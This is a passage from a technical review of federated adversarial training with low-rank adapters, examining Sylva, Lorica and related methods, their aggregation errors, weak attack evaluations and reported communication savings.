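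The missing experiment on refusals would train one model twice with CAT or MixAT, once through LoRA and once on every weight, using the same data and attacks. It would need to report needless refusals as well as attack success, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. The rank results from image classifiers can't replace this experiment, because refusing a request may need a much simpler change to the network than recognising a perturbed photograph. Model size is another open question, because even the 2026 experiments of Cohen and He and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights, all released in 2024 or earlier.

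## Can many clients train one robust adapter together?

Many clients can train one robust adapter together without sharing their images. But in the tests described below, the resulting models are clearly less accurate and less robust than a LoRA model the same researchers trained on all the images together. These adapter results all come from one research group, and the attacks it used appear weak.

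In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, cars or hospitals, train a shared model by sending a server their model updates instead of their data. In federated adversarial training, each client trains on inputs altered by an attack.

### One round of training

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FedProphet*, weight each client's loss by its share of the data. With the attack included, the aim is to find the weights w that solve

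$$\min_w\ \sum_{k} q_k\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where D_k is the data of client k and q_k is its share of all the images. The server can't compute this sum, because the images stay with the clients. Training therefore runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current weights to every client.
2. Each client attacks its own copy of the model with PGD, using its own images, and trains on the perturbed images for one or more epochs.
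3. Each client sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages them in proportion to the number of images, so a client with 3,000 images counts three times as much as one with 1,000.

Without the attack, this is federated averaging (FedAvg), the most common method of federated learning. The attack has to run on the clients because it needs the images and their labels.

### Why the clients pull the model apart

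Suppose the model has a single weight w, and two clients with equal amounts of data have the losses ½w² and 4.5(w − 10)². The average loss is lowest at w = 9. If each client takes one gradient step per round, averaging their results is the same as taking a gradient step on the average loss, so training moves toward 9. But if each client fully minimizes its own loss in every round, the clients return 0 and 10, and the server's average stays at 5. More local training reduces the number of communication rounds but increases this error, called client drift.

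In image classification, drift often starts with uneven labels. If most of a client's photographs are of dogs, its model tends to predict "dog" for ambiguous images, and its classification layer moves away from those of other clients. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem. Chen and colleagues attributed unstable training and lost clean accuracy to uneven labels, and Zhu and colleagues found that the attack increases the differences between clients. The second finding is plausible because each client attacks its own copy of the model, so once the copies differ, the perturbed images they train on differ too.

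FedProx penalises the squared distance between a client's weights and the last shared weights to limit drift. SCAFFOLD and FedGate correct the direction of each client's updates. When Aldahdooh and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without adapters, all three methods gave lower robust accuracy than plain averaging.

Qi, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Sylva*, got the opposite result for FedProx. With the TRADES loss, FedProx raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.12% to 52.85% and accuracy under PGD from 43.39% to 45.42%. The amount of local training may explain the difference. Their clients train for five epochs per round, while those of Aldahdooh and colleagues train for one. After one epoch, clients have drifted less from the global model, so FedProx's penalty on drift has less to correct but can still slow learning.

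### Averaging two matrices

Low-rank adapters add an error of their own, the same one that arises when merging separately trained adapters. Take two clients whose matrices B and A are single numbers:

| | B | A | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The mean change to the weights is 5, but a server that averages B and A separately gets 2 × 2 = 4. For U clients, with B̄ and Ā as the mean matrices, the error is

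$$\frac1U\sum_{u}B_uA_u-\bar B\bar A=\frac1U\sum_{u}(B_u-\bar B)(A_u-\bar A)$$

The error from averaging A and B separately is zero if all the clients have the same B or the same A, and it tends to grow as the clients' matrices drift apart. In an extreme case, one client has B = A = 1 and the other has B = A = −1. Each client's update would change the weight by 1, but the averaged matrices are both zero, so the combined update changes nothing. Clients that start each round from the same adapter are unlikely to end up that far apart.

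In *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence bound for ordinary training that includes the squared size of this error, a term that more rounds don't remove. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the final model will be worse.

The server could average the products BA instead, but the result would no longer fit into the adapter. With 15 clients and rank-4 adapters, the average can have rank 60.

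Freezing the same A on every client solves the problem, because

$$\frac1U\sum_u B_uA=\bar BA$$

If both clients in the table had A = 2, the products would be 2 and 6, and both ways of averaging would give 4. The two ways would also agree if the clients were weighted unequally.

Lorica, the extended version of Sylva, trains LoRA-FA adapters, which freeze A. Averaging B is exact only if all clients have the same A. They should, because they download the server's adapter and A never changes, but the Lorica paper doesn't say so. If each client drew its own random A, the same column of B would act on a different combination of inputs at each client, and averaging B would make little sense. Sylva trains both matrices and sends only those, so its server presumably averages them separately and incurs the error. Qi and colleagues don't discuss this error in the Sylva paper.

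Exact averaging has a price. In tests on sentence pairs, Nguyen and colleagues found that methods sharing only one of the two matrices did well on each client's own data but much worse on data from all clients. Their alternative, FLoRA-NA, keeps both matrices trainable and looks for weights P_u and Q_u that make

$$\Big(\sum_u P_uB_u\Big)\Big(\sum_u Q_uA_u\Big)\approx\frac1U\sum_u B_uA_u$$

In the example, equal weights for B give 2, and weights of ¼ and ¾ for A give 2.5, so the product is the correct 5. With full matrices, the match is usually only approximate. The tests of this method used language tasks without attacks, so its effect on robustness is unknown.

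### The first phase of Sylva and Lorica

Sylva's clients share the adapter but not the classification layer. Qi and colleagues chose this design after a trial with two clients, in which sharing only the adapter gave higher average clean and robust accuracy than sharing both parts. It makes sense if uneven labels mainly affect the classification layer. In each round:

1. Each client downloads the shared adapter and combines it with the frozen network and its own classification layer.
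2. It generates adversarial images with PGD and trains the adapter and the classification layer for five epochs.
3. It uploads the adapter alone.
4. The server compares the adapters, gives each a weight and averages them.

ViT-B goes through 50 such rounds. Lorica follows the same outline and also filters out suspect updates before averaging.

The loss has three parts. In Sylva, with x′ as the perturbed version of an image x, it is

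$$h_y\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+\lambda_2\,\|w_i-w_g\|^2$$

The first part rewards the right answer on the perturbed image, with a weight h_y that depends on how many images of class y the client has. The second penalises different outputs on x and x′, as TRADES does. The third applies FedProx's penalty to the distance between the client's adapter w_i and the shared one w_g.

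Qi and colleagues set λ₁ to 20, four times the largest penalty in the TRADES sweep in the first section. A penalty this large pushes clean and robust accuracy towards each other. The loss has no term that directly rewards correct predictions on clean images.

The class weights, before scaling, are

$$h_c=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{\,n_c}}$$

where n_c is the number of images of class c. They are meant to help rare classes, but with γ = 0.9 they hardly do anything on CIFAR-10. A class with 10 images gets a weight of 0.154, one with 100 gets 0.100, and one with 1,000 also gets 0.100. Fifteen clients sharing 50,000 images have about 333 per class each, so all their classes count practically the same.

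Lowering γ should make no difference either, but in Sylva's tests, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.03% to 56.24% and robust accuracy from 55.03% to 52.97%. Clean accuracy fell at every step, so the program may not compute the weights as the formula does. If it does, these differences are due to chance, and repeated runs can differ by two or three points.

Qi and colleagues also removed each part of the loss in turn. Accuracy dropped most without the first or second part. Removing the first was bound to cause a large drop, since no other part uses the labels. Replacing h_y with equal weights would have tested the class weighting better.

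### Weighting by similarity

In another trial, Qi and colleagues left out the adapters that had drifted furthest from the rest, and both accuracies rose. But those clients may have learned something that the others had not, so Sylva reduces their influence instead of excluding them. The server treats each adapter as one long vector, finds its five nearest neighbours and computes a score from their distances d:

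$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{m=1}^{5}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{im}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A client's weight in the average is proportional to its score times its number of images. With σ² = 1, a client whose neighbours are all at distance 1 counts 7.4 times as much as an outlier whose neighbours are at distance 3, but only 1.2 times as much with σ² = 10. The weighting depends heavily on σ², but the paper doesn't list the value used.

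FedWAvg, which Aldahdooh and colleagues propose, compares only each client's last layer with the shared model's. The closer the two are in direction, the more the client counts. Each of K clients gets a share of at least e^(−2q)/K, where q controls how selective the method is. With q = 1 and 15 clients, that minimum is 0.9%. FedWAvg improved robust accuracy when the labels were highly uneven. Sylva couldn't use this comparison because its clients never upload their last layer.

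### The main experiment

The main comparison uses 15 clients and ViT-B. Qi and colleagues divide the images among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to create random, uneven shares. A lower Dirichlet parameter makes the shares more uneven, and the default is 10. The scores are averages over the clients. DBFAT is a federated adversarial method designed for uneven data. Per-Adv and Per-LoRA give each client its own model, and both use TRADES here.

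| Method (CIFAR-10) | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, PGD training | 39.25 | 45.89 | 42.50 |
| FedAvg, TRADES | 50.12 | 45.04 | 43.39 |
| FedAvg, Gen-AF | 53.42 | 46.95 | 45.73 |
| FedProx, PGD training | 41.04 | 45.28 | 43.63 |
| FedProx, TRADES | 52.85 | 47.45 | 45.42 |
| FedProx, Gen-AF | 54.70 | 48.52 | 46.21 |
| DBFAT | 53.56 | 45.63 | 44.94 |
| Per-Adv | 48.28 | 44.52 | 42.61 |
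| Per-LoRA | 53.02 | 47.21 | 44.32 |
| Sylva | 59.03 | 52.88 | 55.03 |
| Lorica | 60.83 | 54.26 | 57.52 |

The headline claim for Lorica is that it improves clean accuracy by up to 55.0% and robustness by up to 35.3%. Both are relative gains over the weakest method, FedAvg with PGD training, and equal 21.6 and 15.0 percentage points. Lorica gains 6.1 points on clean images and 11.3 under PGD over FedProx with Gen-AF, the strongest of the older combinations. Its gains over Sylva are 1.8 and 2.5 points.

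The Sylva paper's headline gains of 50.4% and 29.5% are relative to the same weak baseline. The paper also claims an average improvement of 48.3% in clean accuracy over Per-Adv and Per-LoRA, but the results in its table average about 25% across its four datasets.

CIFAR-10 is also where Sylva has by far its largest lead under PGD. The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD. The second column shows the best score among the nine other methods, chosen separately for each measure.

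| Data | Best other method | Sylva | Lorica |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.70 / 46.21 | 59.03 / 55.03 | 60.83 / 57.52 |
| STL-10 | 45.83 / 38.87 | 49.11 / 41.48 | 52.13 / 44.07 |
| GTSRB | 79.55 / 69.90 | 80.49 / 72.40 | 81.54 / 73.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.07 / 25.34 | 26.95 / 26.23 | 27.93 / 27.77 |

Lorica beats Sylva in all eight comparisons, by one to three points. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Lorica also freezes A, filters updates and chooses the layers for its second phase differently, so the comparisons don't show whether exact averaging caused the gain.

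### How much do these scores show?

The comparison favours Sylva and Lorica in two ways. First, their scores appear to include the second phase, in which each client retrains a few layers on clean images. Of the older methods, only Gen-AF has a similar stage. Second, each client's test images have the same mix of classes as its training images. Unlike a single shared model, a client with its own classification layer can learn that mix. The comparison also can't reveal the weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found, because it never tests a client's model on other clients' data.

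The attacks are a bigger concern. The main table has no AutoAttack result, and neither paper gives a number for the perturbation budget. As mentioned earlier, accuracy is sometimes higher under PGD than on clean images, and this happens in 16 of the 40 rows of Sylva's comparison. The largest gap is on CIFAR-100, where FedAvg with PGD training scores 12.45% on clean images and 25.27% under attack.

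Like Lorica, Sylva scores higher on CIFAR-10 under PGD than under FGSM. Its lowest score, 51.89%, is under PAP, which uses the public pre-trained network, not the fine-tuned weights, to compute one perturbation for all images. PGD has full access to the model, so it should do more damage than PAP unless its budget was smaller.

Sharing the training among clients also seems to lower accuracy. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Sylva scores 10.7 points lower on clean images and 6.1 points lower under attack than the LoRA model that Qi and colleagues trained on a single machine, although the loss function and length of training also differ. Using the larger ViT-L doesn't close the gap. Sylva then scores 61.51% on clean images and 56.39% under attack, 14.4 and 8.3 points below LoRA on a single machine.

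Aldahdooh and colleagues provide independent evidence on federated vision transformers, but not on adapters. They write that no earlier publication had examined vision transformers in this setting, so they seem to have been unaware of Sylva.

### More uneven data

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an even split and with lower Dirichlet parameters. The main text mentions four uneven splits, but the appendix lists only three parameters (10, 6 and 3). All methods lost accuracy as the data became more uneven, and Sylva stayed ahead throughout. They show these results only in graphs.

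None of these splits is extreme. At the default of 10, a client typically has about 30% more or fewer images of a class than an even split would give it, and at 3, about 55% more or fewer. Every client still trains on many images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At 0.1, most of a client's images would come from one or two classes, which would test a shared adapter much harder and give the class weights a substantial imbalance to correct.

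Accuracy rose when the researchers reduced the number of clients from 15 to 12, 9 and 6. They attribute this to smaller differences between clients. But if the clients divide the same 50,000 images, each has about 8,333 when there are six clients and 3,333 when there are 15, and the additional local data could also have raised accuracy.

### Malicious clients

Sylva assumes that attackers appear only after training. In its example, secure vehicles collect the data and train the model, and less secure vehicles then use it. Qi and colleagues leave malicious clients to future work.

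Weighting updates by similarity offers some protection, because an update unlike all the others gets little weight. This protection fails if attackers work together. If six clients send the same harmful adapter, each has the other five as its nearest neighbours, at distance zero, so all six get the highest possible score.

Lorica's filter addresses this threat, and the paper includes tests with malicious clients. It reports these results and those for more uneven data only in graphs, so small differences are hard to judge.

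Filtering can also remove honest clients. Suppose three clients propose changes of 0, 0 and 9 to a weight. The mean is 3 and the median is 0. Using the median discards the third client's change, which helps if that client is an attacker but hurts if it is the only one with images of a rare class. This may be why a study by Lee, cited by Aldahdooh and colleagues, found that defences against malicious clients considerably reduced robustness in federated adversarial training. FedWAvg never excludes a client, but Aldahdooh and colleagues say it offers no protection against a strongly malicious one.

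### Is a small adapter enough?

In Lorica, all clients share one frozen A, so every adapter has to work with the same few combinations of the input. The Lorica paper warns that this could reduce robustness when clients' data differ strongly.

Tests by Tang and colleagues show how much capacity can matter in federated adversarial training. They used convolutional networks without adapters. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack:

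| What the clients train | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 66.57 / 54.33 | 25.64 / 13.49 |
| Large network, five times the memory | 79.74 / 56.76 | 46.56 / 19.76 |
| Parts of the large network, memory of the small one | 67.14 / 54.13 | 30.18 / 11.78 |

The large network lost nearly all of its advantage when each client trained only part of it. Tang and colleagues explain that each client makes a smaller network robust, and this robustness doesn't carry over well to the full one. Adapters avoid this problem because every client attacks and runs the complete network, including its frozen weights.

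Even the small network has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Lorica's ViT-B, which is far larger and pre-trained. The set-ups differed, so the comparison isn't fair, but it does suggest that Lorica's low clean accuracy is due more to its training than to any limit on what 15 clients can achieve. Training with FedAvg, LoRA-FA and a well-tuned learning rate, then testing with AutoAttack at 8/255, would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the adapter.

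## How much communication does sharing only adapters save?

Clients that share only adapters upload far less per round than clients that share the whole network. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the upload was 254 times smaller for ViT-L and 82 times smaller for ViT-B. Measured upload time fell less, by a factor of about 62 for ViT-L and 19 for ViT-B. These times don't include downloads or account for the number of rounds.

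### Upload size

For a square weight matrix of width d, sending a rank-r adapter instead of the full update makes the upload d/(2r) times smaller with LoRA and d/r times smaller with LoRA-FA, because LoRA-FA clients need to send only the matrix B.

Each size in the table is the number of trained values that Qi and colleagues report, multiplied by four bytes. They don't say which number format they send, but 16-bit numbers would halve every size and leave the ratios unchanged.

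| Network | Full model | LoRA | LoRA-FA | Full ÷ LoRA-FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.6 MB | 2.0 MB | 1.0 MB | 43 |
| ViT-T | 29.5 MB | 7.8 MB | 3.9 MB | 7.5 |
| ViT-B | 339 MB | 8.2 MB | 4.2 MB | 82 |
| ViT-L | 1,169 MB | 9.2 MB | 4.6 MB | 254 |

The advantage grows with model size, as Qi and colleagues conclude, but probably more slowly than the table suggests. ViT-L is more than five times as wide as ViT-T and has twice as many layers, so at equal rank its adapter should be about 11 times as large. The reported adapter is only 17% larger. In the standard placement, the reported adapter sizes would require a rank of about 53 on ViT-T, 14 on ViT-B and 6 on ViT-L. At rank 4, the default in Lorica's tests, the ratios for the three models would be about 100, 288 and 372.

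A higher rank reduces the saving. On ViT-B, robust accuracy with FullLoRA kept improving up to about rank 32. At that rank, a standard LoRA upload is only 18 times smaller than the full model, and a LoRA-FA upload is 36 times smaller.

### How low can the rank go?

*Towards Robust and Efficient Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Heterogeneous Clients* (Koo, Jang and Ok, 2024) measures how accuracy changes as the rank and the uploads shrink. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, across 30 clients for 50 rounds, without attacks. The table gives the total number of values all clients uploaded and the accuracy on Banking77 at three Dirichlet parameters, from mildly to very uneven data.

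| Method | Values uploaded (billions) | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 186 | 92.76 | 90.29 | 67.58 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.99 | 92.80 | 90.47 | 60.96 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.991 | 92.86 | 88.11 | 54.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.249 | 90.61 | 82.24 | 45.78 |
| Frozen A, rank 8 | 0.991 | 87.20 | 77.44 | 40.88 |
| LoRA-A², rank 1 | 0.270 | 93.21 | 91.87 | 68.88 |

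Upload size is proportional to the adapter's rank. Plain LoRA at rank 4 matched full fine-tuning on mildly uneven data while uploading 188 times fewer values, but it was more than 12 points worse on the most uneven data.

Freezing A halves the upload, but so does halving the rank. In Koo and colleagues' experiments, rank-4 LoRA was 6 to 14 points more accurate than rank-8 LoRA with a frozen A, which sent the same number of values. They used a single learning rate for these baselines, so the adapters with a frozen A may have done worse partly because they learned too slowly. Lorica also freezes A and might have done better with a lower rank instead, although its clients had far less uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 10).

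Their own method, LoRA-A², kept its accuracy at rank 1 while uploading 689 times less than full fine-tuning. It trains B in one round and A in the next, so the server can average exactly without freezing either matrix for good. The clients share an adapter of higher rank, but each uploads only the parts that matter most for its own data. To choose them while training B, a client trains for one epoch and gives each column i of B, together with the matching row of A, the score

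$$S_i=\|\Delta B_{[:,i]}\,A_{[i,:]}\|_F$$

which is the size of the change that this column makes to the full weight matrix. The client then keeps the highest-scoring columns across all layers. A layer that needs little adjustment may get none, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

The selection increased computation by 17%. Under adversarial training, the scoring epoch would need its own attacks for the scores to reflect the adversarial loss. The upload counts also exclude client downloads, which Koo and colleagues justify on the grounds that uploading is usually much slower than downloading.

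Clients can also use different ranks, for example because some have slower connections. Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *RBLA+*, study how a server should then combine the adapters. An earlier method, FLoRA, stacks them, placing the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of one another:

$$\begin{bmatrix}B_1&\cdots&B_U\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_U\end{bmatrix}=\sum_u B_uA_u$$

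The sum is exact once the server has weighted the clients, but the stacked adapter's rank is the sum of the clients' ranks. With 15 clients at rank 4, each would upload a rank-4 adapter and download one of rank 60. RBLA+ instead sends each client the best approximation of the combined update at that client's own rank, so a client downloads no more than it uploads. This improves accuracy at a given adapter size, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that it makes uploads smaller. Neither their experiments nor those of Koo and colleagues use adversarial training.

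### Upload time

Qi and colleagues timed uploads from five devices to a server on a fast local network. The table shows the times in seconds for three of the devices, first for the full model and then for Lorica's adapter.

| Network | RTX 4090 | RTX 3090 | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.7 → 0.7 | 1.3 → 0.5 | 1.2 → 0.8 |
| ViT-B | 15.0 → 0.8 | 13.5 → 0.7 | 13.8 → 0.7 |
| ViT-L | 49.9 → 0.8 | 47.6 → 0.7 | 48.2 → 0.9 |

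Lorica's headline claim of a 68-fold improvement in communication comes from ViT-L on the RTX 3090, where communication time falls from 47.6 to 0.7 seconds. The ratio is 62 on the RTX 4090 and 54 on the Jetson, which fits the more cautious factor of 50 that Qi and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. They round times to a tenth of a second, so the 0.7 could be anything from 0.65 to 0.75, and the headline ratio anything from 63 to 73.

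The adapter's upload time can't shrink in proportion to its size, because every upload includes some fixed work, such as preparing the file and opening a connection. On the RTX 4090, the two larger models uploaded at about 23 MB per second. At that speed, sending ViT-L's adapter would take 0.2 seconds of its 0.8-second upload, and the other 0.6 seconds would be overhead. This estimate is rough, since the full ViT-T uploaded at 42 MB per second or more from the same device.

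On a slower connection, the overhead would matter less and the ratio would rise towards 254. At 10 megabits per second, the full ViT-L would take almost 16 minutes to upload. The adapter would take about four seconds, including 0.6 seconds of overhead, so the ratio would be close to 220. Qi and colleagues did not test a slow connection, but they found that upload times rose roughly in proportion to the number of clients as the network became congested.

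On the fast network, uploading the full ViT-L takes 50 seconds, just over 1% of a round, because a client with an RTX 4090 trains for five epochs of about 750 seconds each. Lorica shortens the round by about 27 minutes, but only 49 seconds of that come from the smaller upload. At 10 megabits per second, the full upload would take a fifth of the round, and the adapter would remove nearly all of that time.

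An adapter's size doesn't explain every difference in upload time. On ViT-L, Lorica's uploads took up to about 75% less time than those of Per-LoRA, which gives each client its own LoRA model. Qi and colleagues attribute this to Per-LoRA also uploading the classification layer. But for ten classes, that layer has about 10,000 values, or 0.04 MB, and would add a few thousandths of a second. Per-LoRA also sends both low-rank matrices, A and B, which would add about 0.2 seconds. On the RTX 4090, this leaves more than two seconds of the difference unexplained.

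### What clients download

Upload times don't include downloads. In ordinary federated averaging, each client also downloads the full model every round. Lorica's clients instead download two adapters, one averaged over all clients and one averaged over a cluster of similar clients. The training loss pulls each client's adapter towards a mixture of the two.

Each client must also receive the frozen network once. The table gives the traffic, calculated from the sizes above, for one client that trains ViT-L for 50 rounds, the number Qi and colleagues use.

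| | Full model | Lorica |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads, 50 rounds | 58.4 GB | 0.23 GB |
| Downloads, 50 rounds | 58.4 GB | 0.46 GB |
| Frozen network, once | – | 1.17 GB |
| Total | 116.9 GB | 1.86 GB |

Lorica reduces the combined upload and download traffic by a factor of 169. If clients also have to download the frozen network, the factor falls to 63, because that download is larger than all 50 rounds of adapter traffic. Devices that already have the network for another purpose would not need this download. Lorica's second phase adds no traffic, since each client retrains its chosen layers locally.

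### Does adversarial training need more rounds?

Total communication also depends on how many rounds training takes. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, found that adversarial training can greatly increase this number. They trained every weight of small convolutional networks on uneven data. With five clients and one local epoch per round, a network called NIN converged on CIFAR-10 within 300 rounds in ordinary training but needed about 800 in adversarial training.

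Training longer between uploads saved communication rounds at first, but robust accuracy fell later. NIN's robust accuracy was 27.8% after 50 rounds of 20 local epochs each, compared with 36% after 800 rounds of one local epoch each. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to client drift.

Their remedy, FedDynAT, starts with many local epochs and reduces the number as training goes on. In round t, each client trains for about

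$$E_t=E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

epochs. With E₀ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. FedDynAT also uses FedCurv, a penalty that discourages a client from changing weights that matter to other clients. The table gives the number of rounds, then clean and robust accuracy under PGD-10. VGG is another convolutional network, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

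| Data and network | Clients | One local epoch per round | FedDynAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 5 | 800: 67.5 / 36.0 | 100: 66.8 / 35.9 |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 10 | 1,400: 52.7 / 31.2 (still improving) | 100: 62.6 / 33.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5 | 300: 69.0 / 35.7 | 50: 69.1 / 35.6 |
| EMNIST, small network | 5 | 150: 83.5 / 58.0 | 50: 83.5 / 58.0 |

Uploaded data falls less than the number of rounds because each FedCurv client sends two values per weight, the weight itself and a measure of its importance. For NIN with five clients, one-eighth as many rounds therefore means a quarter as much data. Plain averaging with the same kind of schedule avoids the extra values and came close to FedCurv's accuracy, with 66.8% clean and 35% robust accuracy after 100 rounds.

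Other corrections for drift also need extra communication. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that the methods they tested on vision transformers need up to twice as much communication per round as plain averaging. They also point out that FedDynAT's schedule doesn't help when clients train for only one epoch per round, as some researchers recommend for very uneven data.

### Do adapters change the number of rounds?

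None of these studies measured whether adapters need more or fewer rounds than full fine-tuning under adversarial training. Qi and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, at 30 for ViT-T and 50 for the larger networks, so their results don't show which method converged sooner. Koo and colleagues found that in ordinary training, LoRA at rank 8 matched full fine-tuning after the same 50 rounds on all but the most uneven data. An adapter trained adversarially could behave differently, especially if its learning rate is too low.

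On ViT-L, a client would need 254 times as many rounds with LoRA-FA adapters to upload as much data as it would by sharing the full model. With ten times as many rounds, its total uploads would still be about 25 times smaller. Computation would become the obstacle first, because each round includes many minutes, if not hours, of adversarial training on the client.

Small uploads could also improve robustness. Clients train locally for several epochs between uploads mainly to save communication, and Shah and colleagues found that long local runs harm robustness. With adapters, clients could average after every epoch instead of every five. For ViT-L, the same amount of local training would then take 250 rounds, and each client would upload 1.15 GB in total, slightly less than one full model. Qi and colleagues used five local epochs throughout, so it is not known whether averaging more often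 would make Lorica's models more robust.

### A saving that doesn't come from adapters

*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports 96.9% less communication for a language model with 7 billion weights. Clients train rank-16 LoRA adapters, partly on embeddings perturbed with PGD. The saving comes from compressing each trained value from 32 bits to one (1 − 1/32 = 96.9%), not from sharing only adapters.

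The paper's own comparison confirms that the one-bit step shrinks each upload from 450 MB to 14 MB. Removing any other part of the system leaves the upload at 14 MB. Uploads are also 14 MB with signSGD, an older method that sends only the sign of each value. Even the 450 MB upload seems to contain only adapters, since 7 billion weights at four bytes each would take 28 GB.

The 14 MB probably also understates what clients would have to send. Mohammad and Bayazıt encrypt each one-bit value separately with a 2,048-bit Paillier key, which turns it into 4,096 bits. A 450 MB update has roughly 112 million values, so each client would send about 58 GB per round. Packing many values into one encrypted number would reduce this considerably, but the paper doesn't describe doing this, and its table shows the same upload size with and without encryption.

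The paper's round counts are no more dependable. The total upload falls from 129.15 GB to 4.05 GB, which is the upload size per round multiplied by 287 and 289 rounds, supposedly the numbers needed to reach 98% accuracy. But the same table lists 687 rounds to 98% for a run whose accuracy is only 93.8%. The paper also labels its accuracy curves as simulated.

In the paper, federated adversarial training was tested on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks with adversarially altered text. It reached 74.2% accuracy with full-precision updates and 73.8% with signSGD's one-bit updates. Clean accuracy was also 0.4 points lower with signSGD. If these figures hold up, one-bit updates reduce robustness and clean accuracy only slightly.

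Full updates can also be compressed, so the uncompressed full model is a weak baseline for adapters. At one bit per value, a full ViT-L update would shrink from 1,169 MB to about 37 MB. That is only eight times the size of Lorica's uncompressed adapter, and the client could still train every weight.
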